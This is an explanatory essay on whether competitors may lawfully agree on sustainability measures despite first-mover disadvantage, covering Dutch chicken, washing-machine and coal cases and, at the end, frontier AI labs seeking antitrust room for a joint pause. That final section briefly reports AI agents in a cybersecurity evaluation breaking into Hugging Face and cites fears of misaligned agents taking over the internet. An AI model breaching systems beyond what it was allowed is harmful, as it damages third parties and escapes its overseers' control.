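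The international data are the most relevant to the legal question because one of the 36 items in the competition law index records whether firms may defend an agreement by arguing that its public benefit outweighs the harm to competition. A country that allows this defence gets a lower score. Ding and colleagues did not estimate the effect of this item separately, so their result could come entirely from tougher fines or merger rules.

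Researchers could use the same data to check whether companies changed their conduct in countries that introduced or abolished the public-interest defence. General ratings would be a poor measure, though, because an agreement that transformed packaging might barely change a company's overall score. Article 210a allows a more precise test because it relaxed the EU's rules for sustainability agreements in food and farming but not in other industries. Economists could track particular practices, such as pesticide use or the space given to animals, in markets with agreements and in similar markets without them. They would also have to account for timing, since firms choose when to agree and may do so just when a practice is about to spread anyway.

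## Company testimony and the record of actual agreements

Company data cannot show which agreements firms considered and then dropped. The main evidence of those agreements is what managers say, much of it in surveys that a law firm paid for and in statements by business associations.

### Surveys of abandoned projects

The law firm Linklaters commissioned a poll of 200 sustainability leaders in 2020. According to Scottish Legal News' *Businesses call for changes to competition rules to boost collaboration*, 93% wanted to work closely with their peers on climate change, but nearly six in ten had walked away from joint environmental projects because the legal risk was too high. In 2023 the firm commissioned a survey of 500 sustainability professionals in Britain, the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Of these, 60% had paused or cancelled initiatives for fear of breaking competition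 rules, according to edie's *Corporates cite litigation fears as reasons for poor uptake of ESG collaboration*.

The headline figure of 60% in Linklaters' *Competition Law remains a barrier to sustainability collaborations* counts respondents who are "still put off" collaborating, which is weaker than having cancelled a project. Linklaters' *Competition law and sustainability collaborations* uses the same wording but gives the figure as 57%. The three-point difference hardly matters in a sample of 500, but the wording does, because it leaves unclear how many projects companies cancelled.

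Linklaters also has an interest in the answer, because it sells advice on joint projects. It advertises this advice in *Antitrust and sustainability*, where it also mentions advising one of the main carmakers in the Commission's emissions cartel investigation. That is no reason to think the respondents lied. A sustainability manager knows whether a project stopped after the lawyers objected, but is less well placed to judge whether it would have been illegal. Outsiders can't check, because the percentages come without descriptions of the projects. In *Stepping Up to the Plate*, advisers who had commissioned research of this kind explained that confidentiality prevents them from discussing initiatives that never went ahead.

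Even if companies did drop a project out of legal caution, it may not have been a first-mover case. They might have wanted to share a recycling plant or compare notes on suppliers' emissions. Companies can also use legal risk as an excuse to drop a project that would have cost them money. A more useful survey would ask companies what they expected to lose by going ahead alone, how they estimated that loss, and whether they later went ahead anyway.

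The surveys are better evidence that uncertainty about the law discourages cooperation, including cooperation that is probably legal. Linklaters reported in 2023 that official guidance was starting to give companies more confidence. But the International Chamber of Commerce's statement *Antitrust for climate action* (2025) still described many companies as unsure how the rules apply to them.

### What business associations say

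Business at OECD (BIAC), which represents companies in the OECD's discussions, makes the familiar first-mover argument in *Competition in the Circular Economy* (2023). It argues that companies that move first risk being undercut by competitors, except when the change brings a direct marketing advantage. BIAC's only reference for this is the CMA's draft guidance of February 2023, which described the problem without measuring it in any industry. The citation therefore shows that an authority takes the argument seriously but adds no evidence that it is true.

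BIAC cites cooperation between Coca-Cola, PepsiCo and Dr Pepper, which put $100 million into collecting and sorting used bottles in the United States, and among five food companies that jointly promised more investment in recyclable packaging in Europe. BIAC says these initiatives clearly would not have happened without cooperation, and quotes a Coca-Cola press release to that effect. This may well be right, since a sorting plant is a shared cost. But the companies went ahead under existing competition law, and none of them had to give up a cheaper product that a rival could keep selling.

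BIAC's proposed remedy is to let companies find out whether their competitors will make the same investments. That might be enough in a coordination game, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

BIAC's views on regulation also bear on its testimony. Its *Sustainability and Competition* (2020) warned that green taxes could damage companies' competitiveness and stated a general preference for market-based mechanisms over command and control. Yet binding rules would also protect BIAC's members from undercutting. BIAC speaks for many industries, some of which face foreign competitors that a national law would not reach, so its position is not incoherent. But that position makes it harder to accept that its members want only a level playing field.

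Testimony is more credible when it was not written to persuade an authority. An internal forecast of lost sales, made before anyone considered seeking an exemption, would be much better evidence than a consultation response. A record of a company that went first and lost money, as Lidl did with its bananas, would also be much better evidence.

### Washing machines and coal plants

In January 1999, the European Commission accepted an agreement among members of CECED, the European association of appliance makers, to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines. The members sold more than 90% of Europe's washing machines. The least efficient models were also among the cheapest, so a manufacturer that withdrew them alone would have left buyers of cheap machines to its competitors.

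The Commission concentrated on the benefits and did not estimate how much business a single manufacturer would have lost by acting alone. It calculated that buyers would recover the higher price through lower bills in 9 to 40 months, depending mainly on electricity prices and how often they did laundry. It put the benefit to society from reduced pollution at more than seven times the extra purchase cost. It also considered milder measures, such as information campaigns, and decided they would not work as well. The hypothetical washing-machine agreement in the Commission's 2023 guidelines closely resembles this case and has the same main justification.

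Inefficient machines did disappear, but the EU's energy label was also steering buyers away from them, so the agreement's own effect is hard to isolate. In 2007 the manufacturers gave up voluntary efficiency commitments for large appliances. They complained that governments were failing to act against competitors who put false energy labels on their machines, and asked for legislation. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma would be expected to behave this way once cheating became common.

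The Dutch coal-plant agreement of 2013 fared worse. *Beter geen mededingingsbeperkingen voor duurzaamheid* (Schinkel and Treuren, 2020) recounts that power companies planned to close five plants five years early, which would have removed about a tenth of the country's generating capacity. ACM estimated that higher electricity prices would cost the Dutch €75 million a year, against environmental benefits worth €30 million. The benefits were small mainly because Europe's emissions trading system caps total carbon dioxide emissions and lets companies trade permits. Plants elsewhere could have used the permits the closed plants no longer needed, and the companies refused to take those permits off the market.

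A company that closed its plant alone would have been at a disadvantage, because it would have lost the plant's earnings while its competitors sold their electricity at a higher price. But any company that cuts output alone faces the same disadvantage, and cartels exist to make such cuts jointly. According to Schinkel and Treuren, ACM based its verdict on the balance of costs and benefits, not on who would have moved first. The government later closed the plants by regulation, so the closures did not depend on an exemption.

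### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In February 2013, Dutch poultry farmers, meat processors and supermarkets agreed to replace ordinary chicken in the supermarkets' basic range by 2020. Animal campaigners called the ordinary bird *plofkip*, or "exploding chicken", because it grows so fast. Under the agreement, chickens would live 45 days instead of 40, with 19 to a square metre instead of 21. They would also get straw or grain to occupy them and six hours of unbroken darkness instead of four. The agreement also covered antibiotics, soya feed and emissions.

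The participating supermarkets sold about 95% of the chicken that Dutch consumers bought. They remained free to sell better chicken, and the agreement did not cover exports, which made up about 70% of national production. According to Schinkel and Treuren, the government had not wanted to ban the worst conditions by law because a ban would have applied to exported birds too.

Marc Janssen of the supermarkets' trade association made the first-mover argument to members of parliament at a hearing described in Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*. He said a chain that switched alone would lose out to competitors with lower prices. Price competition between supermarkets made this plausible. Poultry World's *Chicken* reported that Albert Heijn and Jumbo both claimed to have the lowest prices and promoted cheap chicken.

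ACM published its analysis in January 2015. For the underlying survey, the one that Inderst and colleagues later reanalysed, Mulder, Zomer and colleagues (2014), in *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'*, gave each respondent 15 choices between products that differed in seven features, including price. From the answers and an estimate of the environmental benefits, ACM drew up this balance for a kilo of chicken fillet:

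| Item | Euros per kilo of fillet |
|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.68 |
| Environment | 0.14 |
| Public health | 0.00 |
| Total benefit | 0.82 |
| Extra cost | 1.46 |

ACM counted no public health benefit because the industry was going to meet its antibiotics target anyway. It found that costs were well above benefits, and concluded that consumers would be worse off and that the agreement did not qualify for exemption.

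Peter van Horne, the poultry economist who had calculated the €1.46, objected at the hearing that ACM had misused his figure. He had estimated the extra cost of production at 22.2 cents per kilo of live bird. Fillet makes up 16% of a bird's weight, so assigning the whole cost to fillet gives €1.39 a kilo, and an adjustment for the supermarkets' 95% share of the market raises that to €1.46. Van Horne thought the cost should be spread over other cuts too, and that supermarkets might not pass all of it on.

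The result is sensitive to his objection. If fillet buyers had paid only 56% of the extra cost, their share would have equalled the 82 cents of benefit. Buyers of legs and wings would have paid the rest, and ACM would have needed to know what the improvement was worth to them too. The agreement might still have failed, but not by the wide margin in the table.

The benefits are uncertain too. The survey offered lives of 40, 60 or 80 days and densities of 10, 15 or 20 birds per square metre, so Mulder and colleagues had to infer the value of a change to 45 days and 19 birds. If shoppers ignore changes that small, 68 cents is too high. Van Horne thought it too low, because consumers know little about chicken welfare and experts at Wageningen University were much more positive. But the Wageningen experts Mulder and colleagues consulted expected a slight improvement at best. Later measurements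 fall between these views. *Free range indoor broiler chickens have better welfare on average* (Wageningen University & Research, 2022), which uses data on flocks from 2017 and 2018, places the Chicken of Tomorrow between conventional chicken and chicken with one star under the Dutch animal protection society's Better Life label.

### How ACM dealt with the first-mover claim

ACM considered first-mover disadvantage only briefly, because the agreement had already failed on other grounds. It noted that supermarkets had sold several kinds of higher-welfare chicken for years and were using them to stand out from one another. ACM therefore thought it implausible that the agreement was necessary, but added that it had not analysed the point in depth.

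*Valuing Sustainability?*, an economist's post on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, disputes this. The better chicken was a niche product for shoppers less concerned about price, while most of the chicken that supermarkets sold was the cheapest kind. Selling the better chicken therefore did not show what a chain would lose by taking ordinary chicken off the shelf, as the agreement required.

Respondents in the survey were also willing to pay almost €12 a kilo extra for fillet with one Better Life star. In 2014 such fillet cost about €2.60 a kilo more than fillet without a star, yet labelled and organic chicken together made up only 11% of the fresh chicken that supermarkets sold. ACM inferred that supermarkets were failing to explain the benefits to customers and could do better.

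A simpler explanation is that respondents exaggerated, as is usual in surveys. If so, the 82 cents would also be too high, because it came largely from the same answers. That would strengthen ACM's finding that consumers would lose from the agreement but weaken its reason for dismissing the first-mover claim.

Schinkel and Treuren consider the refusal correct and describe the extra space as minute. They also think the agreement would surely have passed if ACM had counted the value that vegetarians and people who already bought free-range chicken placed on better lives for chickens. Campaigners disagreed. Wakker Dier, an animal welfare group, and Foodwatch called the industry's plans greenwashing and wanted legislation, while Natuur & Milieu, an environmental organisation, saw the agreement as a first step that ACM was now blocking. The government rewrote its policy on such agreements the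 following year. Staatscourant's *Beleidsregel mededinging en duurzaamheid 2016* (2016) lists the chicken and coal cases among its reasons, along with an attempt by textile companies to cooperate on living wages abroad.

### What supermarkets sold after the refusal

ACM returned to the subject in 2020, the year the agreement would have taken full effect. It collected the standards of supermarkets with 97% of the market for *Welzijn kip van nu en 'Kip van Morgen'* (2020). The table shows some of them beside the old standard, the refused one and two independent labels.

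| Chicken | Birds per square metre | Days of life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chicken before the agreement | 21 | 40 |
| Chicken of Tomorrow | 19 | 45 |
| Coop, Spar, Hoogvliet and Jan Linders, 2020 | 17 | 45 |
| Albert Heijn, 2020 | 15–16 | 49 |
| Aldi, 2020 | 15 | Unknown |
| Jumbo, 2020 | 13.5 | 49 |
| Better Life, one star | 12 | 56 |
| Organic | 10 | 70 or more |

Every chain met or exceeded the standard that ACM had refused to exempt, apart from a few gaps and disputes, mostly about lighting. According to Wageningen researchers quoted by ACM, all the chains replaced ordinary chicken during 2016 and 2017, well before the agreement's deadline. The share of fresh chicken with a Better Life or organic label rose from 11% in 2014 to 21% in 2018, then slipped to 19% in 2019.

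ACM's chairman, Martijn Snoep, said in the announcement *Dutch supermarkets offer chicken meat that is more sustainable* that businesses had been "perfectly able to switch of their own accord". But in the study behind the announcement, ACM acknowledges that it could not estimate what would have happened if it had approved the agreement, and that chicken welfare might then have improved faster or further. The supermarkets might also have kept to the spirit of the agreement despite the refusal, or used it as a focal point, an obvious standard on which firms can converge without talking. Outside events could have helped too. The label's biggest gain came between 2015 and 2016, when bird flu broke out and, ACM suggests, put pictures of poultry sheds in the news.

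ACM's figures for the price difference between fillet with and without a star imply that fillet without one cost roughly €6.60 a kilo in 2014 and €8.40 in 2019. That rise of about €1.80 is larger than the €1.46 that ACM had thought too much for the Chicken of Tomorrow. General inflation accounts for some of the rise, and the birds were better off than the agreement required. ACM takes this as a sign that consumers will pay for a bigger improvement.

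But supermarket shoppers could no longer buy the old chicken, so their purchases show only that they preferred the new kind to whatever else was on sale. Sales of fillet fell by about 8% over those years, while sales of other fresh chicken rose by around 40%. Some shoppers may have moved to cheaper cuts, although a change in the quality of the consumer panel in 2017 makes the figures hard to compare. Buyers of the cheapest fillet lost it without an agreement, much as they would have with one, except that any chain could have brought it back.

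The improvement also did not extend to chickens raised for export and catering, which made up about two thirds of Dutch meat chickens in 2020 and still came from fast-growing breeds. A later monitoring report on Dutch agriculture, cited in ACM's study of supermarkets' strategies, concluded that consumers' limited willingness to pay was still a major obstacle to making farming more sustainable.

### Campaigners or competition

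A common objection to ACM's account is that campaigners forced the supermarkets to improve. Wakker Dier had been campaigning against *plofkip* since spring 2012, almost a year before the agreement, according to Boeddhistisch Dagblad's *Wakker Dier verkoop plofkip daalt*. Many food manufacturers and hospitals had already switched to a better chicken. After ACM rejected the agreement, the group targeted Aldi, the slowest of the big chains. *Wakker Dier start tv-campagne tegen Aldi*, also in Boeddhistisch Dagblad, reports a television campaign against the chain for lagging behind in the "agreed" replacement of *plofkip*. Wakker Dier was in effect enforcing an agreement it considered too weak.

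Jumbo announced its own chicken with a clearly higher standard. Most of the other big chains told Wakker Dier that they would soon switch to the Chicken of Tomorrow, according to Boeddhistisch Dagblad's *Wakker Dier radiocampagne tegen plofkip bij Aldi*. So the agreed standard survived the refusal, at least as a first step. This supports ACM's suspicion about a focal point and makes the Dutch case a poor example of firms acting completely independently.

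Campaigners lower the profit, shown in the earlier table, that a firm earns by staying "brown" while its rivals go green. For a while, Aldi was the only supermarket selling the cheapest chicken, which would have been the best position in a prisoner's dilemma. But campaigners targeted it on television, and by 2020 it was selling chicken raised with more space than the agreement had required. A supermarket that expects such a campaign will follow its competitors without any contract.

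The objection therefore weakens the claim that competition alone produced the improvement, but it weakens the supermarkets' case more than ACM's. If public pressure could get every chain to improve within three years, a binding agreement was not indispensable. Approval might even have reduced that pressure, because all the chains would have had the same modest standard and campaigners could not have singled one out. Jumbo would still have been free to exceed the standard, but it would have had less reason to.

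Pressure and competition also worked together. Wakker Dier could shame Aldi because Jumbo and other supermarkets had already moved, and those supermarkets had reason to move because shoppers could choose where to buy. Nobody has separated the two effects, though a comparison with similar countries that had supermarket competition but no such campaign might.

The result is unlikely to hold everywhere. Chicken is a familiar product, the public could picture the problem, and a few chains sold nearly all the chicken. A campaign against the makers of an industrial solvent would be harder, and without public pressure those companies might still face a real first-mover disadvantage.

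### Agreements that held improvement or price competition back

The Commission has also punished competitors whose dealings over environmental matters harmed the public. In *Consumer Detergents* (April 2011), it fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever a total of about €315 million for a washing powder cartel. It did not fine Henkel, because Henkel had reported the cartel.

The cartel grew out of a legitimate project, run through the manufacturers' trade association, to make washing powder more concentrated so that households would use less of it and packets could be smaller. Between 2002 and 2005 the three companies also agreed to limit promotions and not to lower their prices as the packets shrank, so that they would keep the savings from using less material per wash. The Commission noted that the environmental aim had not required any of these agreements.

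*Car Emissions*, decided in July 2021, concerned an agreement to limit the environmental improvement itself. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue. Using more of it cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total and spared Daimler, which had reported the others. It was the first time the Commission had found a cartel based solely on restricting technical development.

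The carmakers faced something close to a first-mover problem. A company whose cars cleaned their exhaust more thoroughly might have lost drivers who disliked refilling the tank, and few buyers would have paid more for cleaner air in other people's streets. The fifth step of the first-mover argument is that companies in this position will use an agreement to improve together, but these companies used five years of talks to make sure that none of them improved.

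Schinkel and Treuren add two cartel cases from 2017, over trucks and car battery recycling. They write that part of the collusion in these cases, as in the carmakers' case, served to hinder the introduction of cleaner technology. Such cases show that the danger in Schinkel and Spiegel's model is real, but not how common it is, because competition authorities look for harmful agreements and have no reason to publish a long decision about a harmless one. The companies also acted in secret, whereas firms that ask for an exemption must first explain themselves to an authority. The detergent case is therefore more worrying for a regulator, since it began with an open and respectable project.

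### Informal guidance and recent cases

Since 2004, firms in the EU have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements comply with competition law instead of notifying them for approval. Firms that are unsure can ask an authority for an informal view, and several authorities have encouraged them to do so for sustainability agreements.

In Britain, the CMA announced an open-door policy with its Green Agreements Guidance in 2023. The Fairtrade Foundation was the first to use it, with a plan for grocery chains to commit to buying more Fairtrade coffee, cocoa and bananas over longer periods. WWF-UK, the conservation charity, followed in 2024 with a proposal that supermarkets jointly encourage their suppliers to set targets for cutting emissions. Neither plan would have removed a cheaper product from sale, and the CMA told both organisations that their plans were unlikely to raise competition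 concerns.

The Commission issued its own informal guidance on a sustainability agreement in July 2025. APM Terminals, which runs container ports, wanted to join other operators in buying battery-powered equipment for moving containers. It costs more than diesel equipment, but larger joint orders could help bring the price down. The Commission had no objection as long as the operators kept to certain safeguards. The obstacle here is mostly the small size of individual orders, which a buying group can overcome without forbidding anyone to use diesel.

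In the same month the Commission gave its first opinion under Article 210a, the exemption for food and farming. It accepted guide prices for organic and other environmentally certified wine from Occitanie in southern France. This restriction was more serious because it concerned price, and the Commission had to consider whether it was indispensable. But the growers were already producing the greener wine. Their difficulty was getting buyers to pay enough for them to continue, not fear of starting.

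The Dutch have the longest record. By the autumn of 2020, according to Schinkel and Treuren, ACM had received no usable request, and it hoped more generous draft guidelines would change that. It then approved the carbon-storage pipeline of Shell and TotalEnergies, and in 2022 it let soft-drink makers jointly drop the plastic handles from their multipacks. In October 2023 it set out a formal procedure for informal assessments (ACM, 2023), and firms have continued to come forward. ACM's *Informele beoordeling verbond voor duurzame kleding textiel schoenen* concerns an alliance of clothing, textile and footwear companies whose secretariat submitted its own legal analysis in March 2024.

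Another case comes closer to a classic first-mover problem. ACM's *Informele beoordeling onderzoek retourkosten webwinkels* deals with a May 2026 submission from Thuiswinkel.org, the Dutch association of web shops. Returned parcels cause extra transport and waste, but a shop that charged for returns while its rivals did not could expect to lose customers. The submission, however, concerns research into the cost of returns rather than a common charge, which would be a far more serious restriction of competition.

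### How to read a small number of cases

The three older cases bring the total to eleven proposals in some 27 years. Authorities elsewhere in Europe have dealt with others, but the total is small for an argument that business groups use so often. Among the three older cases, ACM addressed first-mover disadvantage by name only in the chicken case, and it did not analyze it in depth. Most of the newer plans restricted competition so little that nobody needed to decide whether one firm could have managed alone.

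Businesses would attribute the small number of agreements to fear of the law. The surveys partly support this explanation, and so does the Dutch experience, since firms began to come forward once ACM made clear that they were welcome. But most of their proposals were modest. If strict conditions had been holding back many ambitious agreements, some should have appeared when ACM proposed to relax the conditions for environmental agreements. It seems more likely that legal uncertainty had discouraged harmless cooperation.

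Schinkel and Treuren suggest another reason few firms apply, which is that few have a plan that would benefit both themselves and their customers. Consumers who buy the cheap product are hard to compensate with sustainability, so an agreement that treats them fairly enough to be legal may leave the companies no profit.

The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Firms can carry out a plainly legal plan without asking an authority, and they have good reason not to disclose a plainly illegal one. An authority may also informally talk a company out of a bad plan and publish nothing. The number of letters is therefore a poor measure of how many industries have a first-mover problem. Authorities could make this easier to estimate by publishing anonymous summaries of every approach they receive, including withdrawn ones, with each firm's evidence that it could not act alone.

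## The same argument made by AI companies, and the replies to it

Frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, make much the same case as the Dutch supermarkets. A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some developers therefore want permission for joint restraint, meaning an agreement to slow, pause or set conditions on developing or releasing models. Unlike the supermarkets, which wanted to withdraw an inferior product, the developers would be holding back a more capable one.

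### How the argument reached Washington

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described the pressure to neglect safety as a collective action problem. All developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it does better by not cooperating. Nicholas Felstead, a legal researcher, quotes the paper in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) and finds the same reasoning in Anthropic's recent statements.

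OpenAI had made a related promise in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, so carrying out the promise could amount to an illegal agreement. He also notes that the charter has no measurable test for when the promise applies.

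In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a different explanation in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. A company that sees no point in pausing is not being held back by its rivals, so the letter's failure is poor evidence of a first-mover disadvantage.

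Anthropic made its own conditional offer in June 2026, in an essay about AI systems that could design and build their successors. According to Felstead, the company wrote that it expected to slow down or stop for a time if its leading rivals verifiably did so too. It wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to check on one another.

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Senior employees of several companies then signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). Fortune (2026) reported that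 the developers wanted neutral, government-backed rules that bound everyone at once, because a company that slowed alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, as saying that developers must coordinate to survive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more guarded, saying the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. He gave a reason to slow down but didn't address whether one company could do so alone.

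In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider arrangement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Amodei wrote that companies would need government support for some of the coordination, including a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

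Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* nevertheless reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Such an exemption would go much further than Amodei's wording suggests. A waiver for conversations would let rivals share information about a dangerous capability, but would not clearly let them agree to stop building models that have it.

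The companies also tend to conflate two objections to slowing down alone, that it would hurt the company and that it would be futile. In its June essay, Anthropic mostly argues the second, saying that a lone pause would change which company was in front and might let the least cautious ones catch up. A supermarket that sells only better chicken improves the lives of some birds even if it loses money, but a developer that pauses alone may lose money without making the public any safer.

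Futility is the better ground for an agreement, because it would apply even to a company that didn't mind the loss, but it is harder to check. Felstead observes that each developer may think it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that it ought to keep going, though they can't all be right about being more careful.

### What US antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, so the companies lose once the plaintiff proves the agreement, whatever their reasons.

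In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without further inquiry because they are so likely to harm competition. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. If a court classed it as a limit on output, Felstead writes, it would be illegal per se, and the companies would have no chance to argue that it made anyone safer.

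A safety justification might not make the agreement lawful under the rule of reason either. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ethics rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an association of engineers could not make an exception, and the court did not need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous.

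Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards frontier developers because the dangers are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have bought nothing from them. But a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired an engineer. The difference is the scale of the harm, and the reasoning in the 1978 decision does not obviously depend on scale.

The companies would do better to argue that their agreement improves the product for the people who buy it. A shared safety test, for instance, would help customers compare models, and the companies could still compete for the best result. The argument is much weaker for a shared decision to stop.

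Felstead stresses that legal uncertainty is enough to deter a cautious company. If the company loses a lawsuit, it may have to pay three times the damage it caused, and a federal official who approves of the pause can't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing.

### Voluntary, audited and contractual pauses

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett made the most detailed proposal that Felstead examines. Testers would check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed the tests, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other developers, who would stop work on similar models. Researchers would then investigate and reduce the danger, and work would resume once the models met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit.

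| Type of pause | What a developer commits to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing. It decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Audited | A contract with an auditor shared by all the developers, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one developer's failed test still holds back another's product |
| Contractual | A promise to its rivals to stop when a model fails | High, because a court may call it a limit on output |

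To make a pause work, developers would want firm commitments, notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff would use evidence of those same terms to prove an illegal agreement. Green agreements in a prisoner's dilemma have the same problem, since they must resemble a cartel to hold.

The shared auditor gives developers only limited protection from antitrust law. American courts can find a conspiracy among competitors who never deal with one another directly, if each signs up with the same partner on the understanding that the others will too. They found one among book publishers that had each signed an e-book contract with Apple. The auditor could avoid this problem by publishing its results and letting each developer decide how to respond, but then the pause would again be voluntary.

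Verifying a slowdown may be easier to arrange lawfully than committing to one. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for checking any promise to slow down, and each company can invite them in without asking its rivals. On the day of the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). If evaluators in every company published what they found, each developer could see whether its rivals had slowed, but it would still have no assurance that they wouldn't speed up again the next month.

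### A pause under the four EU conditions

Suppose four frontier developers agree to stop training more capable models for six months if independent testers find that one of their models can carry out a large cyberattack unaided. The European Commission would very probably treat this as a restriction by object. Article 101 lists limits on technical development as an example of a prohibited agreement, and the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for such a limit in 2021. The developers would then need an exemption.

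To show efficiency gains, the companies would point to the harm avoided. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $300 billion and the pause made it one percentage point less likely, the expected benefit would be $3 billion. The one percentage point would be difficult to support. The Commission could use electricity bills to calculate how many months a better washing machine took to pay for itself, but nobody has comparable data on runaway agents.

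The benefit also depends on what the developers do with the six months. Amodei argues that an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk. If developers spent the time improving their sales instead, they would only delay the danger. An agreement that included a programme of safety research with published results would therefore have a much stronger claim to benefit the public than one that only stopped training.

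The fair-share condition is easier to meet here than it was for chicken, provided the authority believes in the danger. A collapse of the internet would hurt subscribers to an AI service along with everyone else. Suppose a subscriber would have paid €5 a month for the improvements that the six-month pause delays, or €30 in total. If the authority values preventing one death at €10 million, the pause makes up for this loss if it cuts each subscriber's risk of death by three in a million. An authority that takes the developers' warnings seriously would think the pause could easily achieve that, while one that doubts them would see no benefit to weigh against the loss.

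The authority would also have to count the harm from delaying AI's benefits, since companies that ask it to accept their account of the risks can hardly ask it to ignore what they say about the benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a six-month pause delays those cures by six months, some subscribers will die waiting, and the loss could be far greater than €30 each.

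The companies' own statements provide evidence against the claim that cooperation is indispensable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts better staff and its competitors copy the practice to keep up. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and says that those companies then take more interest in that reason. He considers these effects very strong, though he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. An authority would ask why the same pressure could not produce a slowdown without cooperation.

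The developers can answer that inviting evaluators is a small sacrifice for a company compared with going six months without a better model, so success with the first is weak evidence that the second would work. They could also argue that a milder restriction, such as delaying only the release of new models, would not be enough, because one of Amodei's main worries is that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI, which happens inside the companies before anything is released. They would still have to justify the length of the pause, the models it covers and the test that triggers it.

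The last condition is that enough competition remains. The Commission's 2023 guidelines allow a sustainability agreement to cover a whole industry if the firms still compete vigorously on at least one important aspect, such as price. They also allow firms to eliminate competition for a limited time if this does not affect how they compete afterwards. A six-month pause might therefore pass, though a permanent limit on the rate of progress probably would not. The duty to report failed tests is a further concern, because each developer would learn how far its rivals had got and would still know this when the pause ended.

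Developers outside the agreement make the last condition easier to meet and the others harder. If Chinese companies did not pause, customers would have an alternative, but the danger would fall by less and it would be less clear that the pause achieved anything. A pause that included every capable developer would do the most good but would also need the closest scrutiny.

Constantin writes that Europe has "nobody to ask" for a waiver of the kind Amodei wants. That is largely true, but the Commission can give informal guidance, as it did for battery-powered port equipment. EU procedural rules also let the Commission declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement.

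### Sharing warnings or agreeing to slow down

Congress has exempted some cooperation on security before. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The older National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. But as Felstead notes, the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

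Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have drafted a bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, that covers both kinds of cooperation. It would let companies share information and help one another with specified AI security risks, including theft by hostile states, the use of AI to help make weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. A separate clause would let them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce the same risks.

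Before limiting anything, the companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if they failed to prove this, or if it was likely to increase the risks overall.

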